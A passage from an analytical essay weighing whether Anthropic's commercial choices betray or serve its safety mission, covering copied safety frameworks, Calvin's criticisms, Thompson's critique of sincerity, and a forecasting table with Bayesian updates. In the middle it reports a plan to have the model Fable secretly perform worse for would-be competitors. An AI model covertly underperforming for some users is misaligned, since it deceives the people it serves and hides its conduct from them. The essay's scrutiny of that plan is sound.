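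There is some evidence that competitors have followed Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's scaling policy within months. Dubach replies that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, rejects the company's overall plan but thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. That judgement is somewhat more credible because it comes from a critic.

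Competitors can copy bad practices too. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so by endorsing the bill, Anthropic supported a law that would hold it to its promises. But according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic then became the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which doesn't restrict its internal use of models. If others do the same, Anthropic will have shown the industry how to satisfy the law with weaker commitments.

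The strategy also can't spread precautions that are never profitable, such as those that mainly protect strangers. A race to the top on these precautions needs a law or companies willing to lose money.

### When the mission excuses everything

Anyone who accepts Amodei's argument that a developer has more influence when it leads can describe almost any commercial decision as safety work. Anthropic could say that it released a model to fund research or withheld one out of caution, and that it has to keep its lead, or catch up, to have influence. The charitable reading then has the same flaw as the cynical one, because nothing Anthropic did for money would count as evidence against it.

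In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange in October that tested this reading. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its mission. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the looser scaling policy, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

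Amodei answered with his own list of things that he said had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business, defended the changes to the safety policies as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the remaining three items, including the draft bill, better. Mowshowitz agrees that many of the acts on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

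Amodei's admissions count in his favour, since someone who believed the mission excused everything would have had nothing to admit. But he admitted mistakes only in how Anthropic handled things, not in its basic strategy. The draft bill also weakens the evidence from his public support for stricter state rules, since it would have abolished some of those rules.

Thompson thinks the company's sincerity is part of the problem. When Anthropic released Fable, it planned to secretly make the model less useful to anyone developing a competing language model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. After complaints, it agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model instead. In a passage Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson says he saw a hard-nosed business decision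 to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's supporters saw a regrettable but understandable safety decision.

Thompson thinks the supporters are sincere. In his view, Anthropic's safety arguments persuade its staff because the company believes them, and that belief lets it excuse one self-serving decision after another. He compares it to Apple, which has always presented decisions that suited its business as good for its users, and was often right. But people can choose not to buy a phone, and he is more worried about people who are certain of their own good intentions building something that could rival the power of a state.

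If Thompson is right, evidence of sincerity is less reassuring than it seems. People usually care about a company's motives because they expect a sincere company to behave better when nobody is watching. The secret restriction on Fable suggests that a company may also feel entitled to hide things because it is sincere. Good motives would then justify trusting the company's aims but not supervising it less.

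### What each side could predict

Both readings can become testable again if their supporters say in advance what they expect. Thompson made some such predictions in June 2026. He expected Anthropic to limit direct access to its models over time and steer customers towards its own products, citing safety. He could also imagine it citing safety to train models on the customer data it had begun to keep. Anthropic has since moved the other way for many business customers, by letting them store that data themselves. But neither prediction would distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one, because Thompson expects even a sincere Anthropic to act in its own interest.

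CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing and using its lead for safety research. CA23 doubts that the lead will be longer than a month. This strategy allows a better test, because a charitable observer could predict that Anthropic will pause even with so short a lead, while a cynic could predict that it will decide it can control a slightly more capable model.

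The table lists three more events that the two sides could bet on. The probabilities only illustrate what a reasonable supporter of each reading might say.

| Event before the end of 2027 | Cynical forecast | Charitable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps or lengthens its 14-day wait before using new frontier models in AI research, even after a competitor releases a better one | 20% | 65% |
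| Anthropic backs a federal bill that lets outside testers block internal training and leaves stricter state laws in force | 10% | 50% |
| Anthropic withholds a finished model for at least three months while a competitor sells one that is equally good | 5% | 25% |

An observer who gives the charitable reading a 50% chance should raise that to 83% if Anthropic backs such a bill, because the event is five times as likely if that reading is true. If Anthropic doesn't back one, the observer should lower it to 36%. The third event would be equally strong evidence if it happened, but its absence would lower the probability only to 44%, since even people who hold the charitable reading don't expect it.

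The forecasters would also need to agree on the terms. The critic who set a test during the Pentagon dispute never said how large a "great cost" had to be, so both sides can still claim that the result supports them. A better test would have specified an amount, such as $1 billion in expected revenue, and named someone both sides trusted to estimate the cost.
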